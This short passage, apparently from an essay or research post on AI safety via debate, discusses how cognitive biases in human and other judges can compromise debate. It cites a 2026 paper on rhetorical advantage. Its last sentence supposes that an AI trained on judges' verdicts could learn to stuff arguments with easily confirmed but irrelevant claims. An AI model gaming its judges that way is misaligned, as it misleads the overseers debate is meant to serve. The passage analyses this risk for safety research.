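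The debate-training experiments all used AI judges, but people make systematic mistakes too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage with human judges even when the question has a known correct answer, and concludes that cognitive biases do compromise debate. The Lojban judges may have had a similar weakness, if finding support for any part of GPT-4's argument made them more confident in all of it. An AI trained on their verdicts might learn to fill its arguments with claims that are easy to confirm, even if they don't settle the question.
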